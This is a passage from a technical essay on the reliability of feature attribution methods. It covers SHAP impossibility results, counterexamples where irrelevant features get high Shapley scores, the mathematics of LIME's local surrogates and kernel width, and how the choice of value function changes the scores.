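where $X_j$ is the feature's value in a random row of the background data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, include a short proof. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, the score is $\beta_j$ times the feature's distance from its average. If a credit score falls by 2 points for each missed payment and the average applicant has missed one, an applicant who has missed four gets a score of −6 for missed payments.

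These scores don't depend on any convention for dividing joint effects among features, because there are no joint effects to divide. A similar result holds for Faith-Shap, which gives groups of up to $\ell$ features their own terms. If no effect in the value function involves more than $\ell$ features, the regression behind Faith-Shap fits the value function exactly, and its terms equal those effects.

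The score recovers the height of one feature's curve at one point, measured from the curve's average. It doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling there.

### One score and the effect of a change

Suppose a lender's model gives a probability of approval that depends only on income, which is scaled from 0 to 1, and that the background applicants' incomes are spread evenly over that range. Here are three such models, each made up of one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1.

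| Model | Income 0 | Income 0.5 | Income 0.75 | Income 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Peaked | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Levelling off | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

An applicant with an income of 0.75 has a 0.75 chance of approval under all three models, and income gets a Shapley value of 0.125 in each. Earning a little more would raise the chance under the first model, lower it under the second and not change it under the third. The applicant can't tell which of these would happen, even if the lender discloses the prediction and the average along with the Shapley value.

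Bilodeau and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for any input and for almost any pair of behaviours one might want to tell apart. They treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the output varies when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for instance that it rises or that it falls. The user sees the attribution and chooses between the hypotheses by any rule at all, including rules that involve tossing a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method,

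$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets one half for each, which reaches the limit. So no rule for reading the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

An attribution method is linear, in the narrow sense used here, if each feature in an additive model gets the attribution that its own term would get if that term were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear in this sense. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a reference input, is also complete and linear for suitably smooth models.

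The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the background data must fall outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the model class must contain models that behave as the hypothesis requires near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy the second assumption. The theorem fails for linear models, which do not satisfy it.

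The proof generalises the income example. Completeness means that the score in a one-feature model equals the output at the input minus the average output. Raising or lowering the model's curve outside a neighbourhood of the input changes the average, and therefore the score, without changing the model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score. Linearity extends this result to many features, since one can build an additive model and adjust its terms one at a time.

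We can build two models with the same scores, one for each hypothesis. The user's rule receives the same input from both, so it chooses the second hypothesis with the same probability, $h$, in both cases. Specificity is then at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$.

Bilodeau and colleagues worry about this in practice, citing a study of cancer trials whose researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In the rising model above, income gets a Shapley value of exactly zero for an applicant whose income is 0.5, because the model's output there equals its average, even though income is the only feature the model uses.

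### How far the theorem reaches

A worst-case result doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a simple family of models, $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They take an input of 1 and background data with a mean of zero and an average $n$th power between one half and one. The score and the slope then have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models but fewer than half.

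The theorem also concerns a user who sees the explanation of a single input, such as a rejected applicant with one letter. A second applicant with an income of 1 would get a score of 0.25 from the rising model, 0 from the peaked one and 0.125 from the one that levels off, which is enough to tell the three apart. Scores for many applicants, which a bank can collect from its own model, trace the whole curve of an additive model. That is why Selbæk and Hammer could rebuild so much of their models' behaviour from pooled scores.

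The theorem covers only complete methods, so it doesn't apply to LIME or to the gradient of the model at the input, which is the slope in each feature's direction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at the same task. But the gradient can be wrong about any change large enough for the slope to vary.

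They then tested five methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

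The first task was unfair to SHAP because the simulated user predicted an increase whenever the score exceeded some threshold, without looking at the feature's value. This user would make mistakes even with a linear model, where a feature that raises the output gets a negative score for anyone below average on it. A user who also checked whether the applicant was above or below average on the feature would get every answer right for such a model.

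This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when its reference point was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so the sign of its score shows whether increasing it from there raised or lowered the output overall. The theorem still holds, because it covers any rule for interpreting the scores at a given input, including rules that use the feature's value.

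To find out what a model would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying it directly. For the applicant with an income of 0.75, this takes only two more queries, one with a slightly higher income and one with a slightly lower one. Questions about several features at once take more queries. Suppose ten pixels of an X-ray might contain a watermark, and we want to know if changing them by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, roughly 20,000 random queries will detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm.

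For comparison, computing exact Shapley values for ten features with 100 rows of background data takes about 100,000 queries. But with direct querying, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and the results apply only to the question that prompted them.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

The theorem requires features that vary continuously, but an eligibility criterion in a trial is either applied or dropped. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have studied models with on-off features by comparing exact Shapley values with what follows logically from the model.

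A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The loan applicant with all three risk factors has two minimal sufficient sets, one containing only the large loan and the other containing housing and education, so all three features are relevant.

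Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the features appearing in the minimal sets that are enough to keep a prediction also appear in the minimal sets that would have to change to get a different one, and vice versa. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the smallest counterexample, which has two features and four possible inputs. It contains an adjustable number, set to 1 here.

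| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2, and changing feature 1 to 0 always changes the output. So feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, the value of a set of features is the model's average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1) on those features:

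- With neither feature known, the average of all four outputs is 0.
- With feature 1 known, the average is 1.
- With feature 2 known, the average of 3 and 1 is 2.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=1$$

Feature 1, which determines the prediction, has a Shapley score of 0, and feature 2, which is irrelevant, receives the entire attribution. Changing the adjustable number can make feature 2's score as large as we like while feature 1's score stays at 0.

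Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to regression models, whose outputs are quantities. This answers the objection that averaging −5 and 3 is meaningless if they are only class labels. They count the output as unchanged if it moves by less than a chosen tolerance. The result does not depend on abrupt jumps in the output, since they construct counterexamples that are continuous, with a limit on how steeply the output can change, and argue that others can be differentiated any number of times.

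Shapley values can also be misleading for models with only two outputs, 0 and 1. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with four on-off features, where the model outputs 1 when feature 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on. With all four on, the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set consists of features 1, 2 and 3. When all three are on, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 4, so feature 4 is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 11/64, or about 0.17, while the three relevant features get about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, and that score is positive even though the prediction is 0.

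They prove that functions like this exist for any number of features from four upwards, but this does not show that such functions are common. With ten features, their lower bound on the number of functions in which some irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one is about $2^{247}$, a tiny share of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions. They call their bounds fairly loose.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides better evidence of how often the problem occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva tested all 65,536 functions of four on-off features on all 16 inputs. In 61.72 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The rate for individual predictions is lower, because a function counts towards that figure even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. It occurred in 105,184 of just over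 a million combinations of function and input, or about 10 per cent.

Most of those functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to compute. In decision trees trained on six public datasets with binary features, between 3 and 59 per cent of inputs had such a misranking, and the share was above half for three of the six datasets. These figures treat every possible input as equally likely, which real inputs rarely are.

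### Is the value function at fault?

None of these examples violates Shapley's properties. The null-feature property guarantees a zero score only to a feature that never changes the value function, and feature 2 in the small table does change it. If we know nothing else about the input, learning that feature 2 is on raises the average output from 0 to 2. The increase comes from inputs where feature 1 is off, which the average includes even though feature 1 is on in the input we are explaining.

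A defender of SHAP can therefore say that relevance is the wrong standard. The scores divide up the gap between this prediction and the average one, and feature 2 helps to account for that gap. Relevance concerns a different claim, about what would guarantee this prediction, and as Shanklin and colleagues point out, faithfulness depends on the claim being checked. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it is less help to someone who reads the scores to find out what to change, because changing feature 2 would not change the output.

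Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors now blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a value function should have to avoid these faults, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the faults solely to the choice of value function. In the most recent version, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the corrected scores must be zero for irrelevant features and only for them, and must not depend on which numbers represent the classes. The method must also work when the outputs aren't numbers.

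*The Explanation Game* draws on value functions common in game theory, citing 1954 work by Shapley and Martin Shubik. In a voting game, for example, a coalition either wins or loses. The natural counterpart gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. A feature's contribution to a set is then always 0 or 1, and it is 1 for some set exactly when the feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set. So the scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones.

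In the small table, this value function gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. In the four-feature example, the relevant features get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. The loan applicant's scores are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A set of that applicant's risk factors is sufficient exactly when it produces a high rating with everything else at the reference point, so the two value functions are the same in this case. The correction gives credit to the right features, but its scores don't show how those features combine, since each feature still gets 1/2 under both AND and OR.

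Replacing the average with a fixed reference point does not reliably fix the problem. In the small table, a reference point of (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 4, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. A reference point of (0, 1) gives −2 and 0, so only the relevant feature has a nonzero score.

The corrected scores are also harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva originally doubted that anyone could repair the definition without making the scores too hard to compute. For a class of logic circuits that includes binary decision trees, exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero only for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so no fast method can compute such a score for the whole class unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding relevance is tractable for decision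 trees themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* describes the new value functions as at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

Sufficiency is also a strict test, because a set of features fails if any combination of values for the other features would change the prediction, even a combination that never occurs in practice, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The value function depends only on whether the set guarantees the prediction, so it leaves out how far the output moves, which users of regression models often want to know.

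### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Shapley's uniqueness theorem guarantees only that exactly one formula has the four properties. It is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it seems to leave no room for choice. Huang and Marques-Silva object that the case for using Shapley values in explanation is purely axiomatic, and that no one has proved that the values capture any property specific to explanation. Kumar and colleagues (2020) had earlier given simple models whose SHAP scores can be calculated exactly and, in Bilodeau and colleagues' summary, disagree with human intuition.

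The impossibility theorem depends mostly on completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the prediction. This requirement is hard to give up in a game about money, where the players have earned a fixed sum that must be divided among them, but a prediction doesn't have to be divided among features. The effects of removing each feature in turn add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, and completeness rules out both sets of numbers because the prediction is 1 in each case.

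Bilodeau and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that requiring attributions to add up to something meaningful is poorly suited to questions about what the model would do in other circumstances. The requirement does suit a customer whose insurer charges her £100 more than average and who wants an itemised account of the difference, since the items have to add up to £100. But the items don't have to add up if she wants to know how to lower the premium, and the insurer would do better to run the model again with the changes she has in mind.

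## What has been proved and measured about LIME's local model

The theorem about guessing doesn't apply to LIME because LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction. Theorems specific to LIME show that if a model is linear, the scores are proportional to its coefficients, and features that the model doesn't use get zero. But the same proofs show that a score can differ greatly from the effect of a small change to the input.

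### What LIME computes for a table

In the loan example, "off" meant a reference value. For continuous features in a table, LIME's software instead divides each feature's range by default into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training rows. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. A feature counts as "on" if its value in the copy falls in the same bin as the original value. The scores therefore apply to statements such as "income is between £30,000 and £45,000".

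Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and gave a formula for those values. It simplifies to a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j \text{ in the input's bin}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j \text{ in another bin}\bigr]$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the altered copies that uses the kernel weights.

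For a linear model, LIME's score for a feature is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average inside the bin and its average in the other bins. Suppose a model's output rises by one unit for each unit of income, and the sampled incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Applicant's income | Average income in that bin | Average income in the other bins | LIME score |
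|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

The scores are proportional to the model's coefficient, but the constant of proportionality depends on the applicant's bin and can be negative. The scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, even though an extra unit of income has the same effect on everyone in this model. Like SHAP's scores for a linear model, they mostly reflect whether the applicant's income is high or low compared with other people's.

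The constant can also be zero. Suppose the sampled incomes in the four bins average £10,000, £20,000, £40,000 and £90,000. An applicant in the third bin then gets a score of zero for income, however steeply the output rises with income, because the other three bins also average £40,000.

LIME gives a feature that the model ignores a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, even if that feature correlates with one the model uses. The model's average output is the same inside and outside the ignored feature's bin because LIME samples each feature independently.

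These results require continuous features, a model with bounded outputs and an input within the range of the training data. They also assume that LIME scores every feature instead of first selecting a few, and that the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. The software applies a small penalty, but it makes almost no difference with thousands of copies and a reasonably wide kernel.

The proof's bound on the number of copies is very loose. For ten features and outputs between −1 and 1, the proof requires about $10^{20}$ copies to guarantee that the scores are within 0.1 of their limits 95 per cent of the time. In Garreau and von Luxburg's simulations, 5,000 copies were enough for the scores to cluster around the predicted values.

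Because the limit depends on the input only through its bins, two people in the same bins get the same scores even if the model treats them differently. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants with incomes above 0.9, again with incomes spread evenly. Applicants with incomes of 0.95 and 0.8 are both in the top bin. The model approves 40 per cent of the copies in that bin and none in the others, so income gets a score of 0.4 towards approval for both applicants, even though the model rejects the second. The scores can also change completely at the edge of a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts when they applied LIME to regression trees, whose outputs jump in this way.

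Researchers have extended the theory from tabular data to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for word scores and finds these scores meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, an image patch's score resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores. The guessing theorem does apply to Integrated Gradients, so this resemblance may help explain why LIME did little better than guessing on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

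### How the kernel width can cancel a score

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already analysed a simplified version of LIME. It weights each copy by its actual distance from the input, while the default version weights it by how many features have moved to another bin. They tested it on a ten-feature model with the output $10x_1-10x_2$. With a kernel width of 1, the scores clustered around 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the other eight. LIME found the right two features, but the first one's score was almost three times the size of the second's, although their coefficients are the same size. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's score disappeared.

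The score is still the feature's coefficient times the gap between its averages inside and outside the bin. The kernel pulls the centre of the weighted copies towards the input, and the kernel's width determines how far. At one particular width, the centre can land exactly in the middle of the bin. The copies inside and outside the bin then have the same average, and the score is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the sizes of the scores.

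The default weights avoid this problem for linear models because they treat all values outside the bin alike, wherever they lie. The averages inside and outside the bin then don't depend on the width. But if features interact, the width still matters, because it determines how often the other features are on. Suppose the weight of a copy is multiplied by $w$ for each feature switched off. For the loan applicant with all three risk factors, the scores are

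$$\beta_{\text{loan}}=1-\frac{1}{(1+w)^2},\qquad \beta_{\text{housing}}=\beta_{\text{education}}=\frac{w}{(1+w)^2}$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives the wide-kernel scores calculated earlier, and setting it to a quarter gives the narrow-kernel scores. As the kernel narrows further, all three scores approach zero. Zero is correct for single changes, none of which would lower this applicant's rating, but the scores then don't show the effect of making two changes together.

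Interactions can also make a score change sign as the kernel widens. If a feature adds 1 to the output when a second feature is on and subtracts 2 when the second feature is off, the first feature's score is $(1-2w)/(1+w)$. This score is positive for a narrow kernel, zero at $w=\tfrac12$ and negative for a wide one.

### How local the local model is

LIME's default kernel is wide. Garreau and von Luxburg give its width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. At this width, a copy that falls outside the input's bin on every feature still has 51 per cent of the weight of a copy that matches on every feature, for any $d$. The surrogate therefore fits the model's behaviour across most of the range of the training data, with some extra weight on copies that resemble the input.

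The kernel also doesn't take into account how far a feature has moved. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, illustrate this with a model that has two features and a boundary at $x_1=0$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1>0\\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1\le 0\end{cases}$$

They fix the second feature at 2, so the output is 8 on the right of the boundary and −4 on the left. They draw the background data from standard normal distributions. A tiny change in $x_1$ can change the output by 12 near the boundary but has no effect far from it, so they argue that the first feature should get a larger score near the boundary.

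SHAP's scores for this example are easy to calculate. The average output is 0.5 if neither feature is known, and 2 if only the second is known. If only the first is known, the average is 2 on the right and −1 on the left. On the right, the first feature's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0.5)+\tfrac12(8-2)=3.75$$

On the left, it is −3.75. The score is the same at $x_1=0.01$ as at $x_1=3$. LIME's scores for the first feature also stay constant on each side of the boundary.

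The model uses only the sign of $x_1$, so a constant score is a reasonable explanation of why this output differs from the average. But it is a poor guide to whether a small change would matter.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP for that purpose, which gives more weight to background rows close to the input. Suppose all the nearby rows have a second feature of about 2, and a share $q$ of them lie across the boundary from an input on the right. The first feature's score is then about $12q$, which falls to zero as the input moves away from the boundary. Neighbourhood SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average output in the neighbourhood, so users can't compare them directly with ordinary SHAP scores. If the neighbourhood is too small, all the scores approach zero.

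Fitting a straight line close to the input can also give a feature the wrong sign. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a local ridge regression to the same model, the second feature got a positive score for $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, even though increasing that feature lowers the output there. The slope for that feature is −4 on that side of the boundary and 8 on the other, so a fit that mixes the two can give a positive score once about a third of its weight lies across the boundary.

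### When a narrower kernel gives a worse fit

The usual justification for local surrogates is that even a complicated model looks simple at close range. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that narrowing LIME's kernel can make the surrogate worse. They turned off LIME's binning and explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset. At a kernel width of 0.1, every score was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the feature ranking. For the two wines whose results they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most 60 per cent of the variation in the forest's outputs.

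The zeros arise because LIME first makes its copies and then weights them. With on-off features and the kernel from the original paper, a copy with one feature off has a weight of $e^{-100}$ at a width of 0.1. Almost all the weight is on the input itself, and a single point does not determine a slope. In exact arithmetic, an unpenalised regression could use the tiny weights, but even a small penalty on the coefficients would outweigh them and push the scores to zero. Unlike these zeros, the loan applicant's zeros correctly describe the effects of single changes.

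S-LIME draws its copies from a region whose size depends on the width, and weights them all equally. For images, it fades patches partway to black instead of removing them. If the model is smooth, the scores approach its gradient as the region shrinks. For each method, Gaudel and colleagues chose the width that gave the best average R² on the test inputs.

| Model | Data | LIME R² | S-LIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|
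| Logistic regression | COMPAS | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network | Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| ResNet, a deep neural network | FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| VGG16, a deep neural network | MNIST images of digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Some of the improvement in R² may come from fitting a smaller region, where a smooth model is nearly linear. But S-LIME was also better at finding the features a model used. For the logistic regression on COMPAS data, it identified all of them, while LIME identified 52 per cent on average.

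S-LIME offers no clear advantage for decision trees and random forests. Their outputs are constant except at jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the scores are zero when the region is small enough. S-LIME also doesn't work for text, since there is no natural way to delete half a word. Even where it works well, the best width can vary between inputs. For three inputs to the same ResNet, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

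### Noise from sampling

LIME uses randomly perturbed copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often each feature was among the top three.

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on data that a decision tree divided into six regions using three of eight features. In each region, a linear rule based on three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on this data and used LIME to explain one point from each region. The features LIME selected varied between runs, and in three regions it selected features that divided the data in place of features in the local rule. When they sampled perturbed copies ten times closer to the input in one of those three regions, LIME selected the three features in the local rule.

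They treat the earlier selections as failures, but the dividing features do affect the label, because changing one can move a point into a region with a different rule. The wide sample measures effects across regions, and the narrow one measures effects near the point. More runs or more copies at the original width would not have made LIME choose the local features.

LIME's feature selections can be stable without being informative about the model of interest. Zhang and colleagues had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk ratings. LIME selected nearly the same features, including race and age, in every run and for both defendants they examined. They took this as a sign that COMPAS probably uses demographic features. This inference has the same weakness as ProPublica's regression, because the forest may have used race even if COMPAS did not.

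We can estimate the size of the noise from the standard formula for a regression coefficient. If the copies have roughly equal weights, the standard error of a score is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $q$ is the share of copies with the feature on, and $s$ is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. With four bins, $q$ is a quarter. If $s$ is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01 with 5,000 copies and 0.03 with 500. Features whose scores differ by less than this can easily swap places between runs, which changes the explanation if only one of them fits within the feature limit.

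More queries reduce this error, but halving it takes four times as many. Gaudel and colleagues describe two other approaches. DLIME replaces the random copies with a cluster of similar training rows, so it gives the same scores every time. OptiLIME uses the finding that wider kernels give more stable scores to choose a width that balances stability against fit.

### Error that more queries cannot remove

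Even with unlimited copies, the surrogate can be wrong because a linear function of on-off features can't always match the model. In the earlier example, where the output equals income, the surrogate predicts 0.875 for everyone in the top bin. An applicant with an income of 0.99 has an output of 0.99, so the surrogate's prediction is 0.115 too low. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the simplified version generally has an error of this kind at the input, even for linear models.

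Reducing the error caused by the surrogate's form requires a different surrogate, perhaps with finer bins, a smaller neighbourhood or interaction terms. A user can check whether this error or sampling error matters more by running LIME again with many more perturbed copies of the input. If the scores stabilise but R² stays low, the problem is the surrogate's form.

A surrogate that fits poorly also gives noisier scores, because the gap $s$ in the formula for the standard error measures how badly it fits. If the fit were perfect, any large enough sample would give the same scores. DLIME removes the differences between runs but not the error of form, so it can give the same misleading scores every time.

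### A different linear fit for each neighbourhood

In 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed a general account of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. In it, each method fits a linear model to the original model over some neighbourhood of the input, and the methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. Han et al. proved that no method is best over all neighbourhoods.

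The AND function from earlier shows why, since every linear fit to it has errors somewhere.

| | Both features on | One on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit to copies with at most one feature off | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LIME, half weight per feature removed | 8/9 | 2/9 | −4/9 |

The first fit gives each feature a score of 1. It is exact when only one feature changes, but off by 1 when both change. KernelSHAP's fit is exact at the input and the reference point, and off by 0.5 when only one feature changes. LIME's fit is not exact at any point, but it has the smallest average squared error under LIME's own weights.

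On this account, the better method is the one whose neighbourhood contains the changes the user cares about. For a rejected applicant who can change only one thing before reapplying, that neighbourhood is the set of copies of the application with one feature altered.

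## How the treatment of absent features changes the scores

A model can run on a copy of an application with one feature altered because the copy is still complete. Shapley values also require the model's output when some features are unknown, but a model trained on three columns can't run on two. Any method that leaves features out has to substitute other values, and the attribution scores depend on which values it uses.

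### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the input's values for the known features, and let $\bar S$ be the set of absent features. The simplest value function takes the absent values from a fixed reference point $x'$, as in the loan example:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

The interventional value function, also called marginal, takes them from a random row $X$ of the background data and averages the outputs:

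$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function does the same but uses only rows that agree with the input on the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose we know an applicant is 19 but have to fill in the length of their credit history. The first method uses the reference applicant's history, the second uses the histories of applicants of all ages, and the third uses only those of other 19-year-olds.

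Because Shapley values are linear, the interventional scores are the average of the fixed-reference scores over all background rows. If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional scores are the same. Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples with on-off features treat every input as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so switching between these two value functions would not change their scores.

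The interventional method takes the values of all absent features from one row, so it preserves the relationships among those features and breaks only their relationships with the known ones. LIME's default method for tabular data draws each feature separately, which breaks both kinds of relationship.

### A feature and its exact copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

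| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional method still fills in $x_1$ with 0 half the time. The conditional method fills it in with 1, because $x_1$ is 1 in every row where $x_2$ is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

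$$\text{interventional: }\;\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=0$$

$$\text{conditional: }\;\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14$$

The conditional scores give half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. This raises the number of non-zero scores from one to two, although the model and the prediction are the same.

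A fixed reference point of (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, and a reference point of (1, 1) gives scores of 0 and 0. With a fixed reference, a feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

As in Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples, this doesn't violate the null-feature property, because learning $x_2$ raises the conditional value from 1/2 to 1. Janzing and colleagues object that the test should be whether the model itself depends on the feature.

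### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Age may affect credit history in the world, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and we can change one of those numbers without changing the others. The interventional average is the effect of setting some inputs and leaving the rest alone, so calculating it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the program.

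Janzing and colleagues disagreed with SHAP's original justification. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and approximated them with the interventional average, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues thought the interventional average was correct and the definition was wrong, so researchers who tried to approximate the conditional expectations more closely were making SHAP worse.

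Interventional scores ignore how features affect each other in the real world, though their name can suggest otherwise. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for scores that account for these effects. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) calculate such scores from a causal graph in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. In the example with the copied feature, the causal scores are 1/2 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and the causal scores are 1/4 each. The interventional scores are 1/2 and 0 in both cases.

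Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) favoured the conditional version and developed ways to estimate it when features depend on each other. Christopher Frye and colleagues also wanted to account for those dependencies. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), they objected that the interventional version runs the model on "impossible data points".

### Inputs that never occur

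The example with the copied feature shows how much those impossible points can matter. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur, but the interventional calculation also uses the model's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we call these outputs $a$ and $b$, and keep the outputs for the two real inputs at 0 and 1, the interventional scores are

$$\phi_1=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

The training data contain no information about $a$ or $b$. All the models in this table make the same predictions on every input that occurs.

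| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Outputs $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Outputs their mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Extrapolates wildly | 3 | 0 | 1, −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

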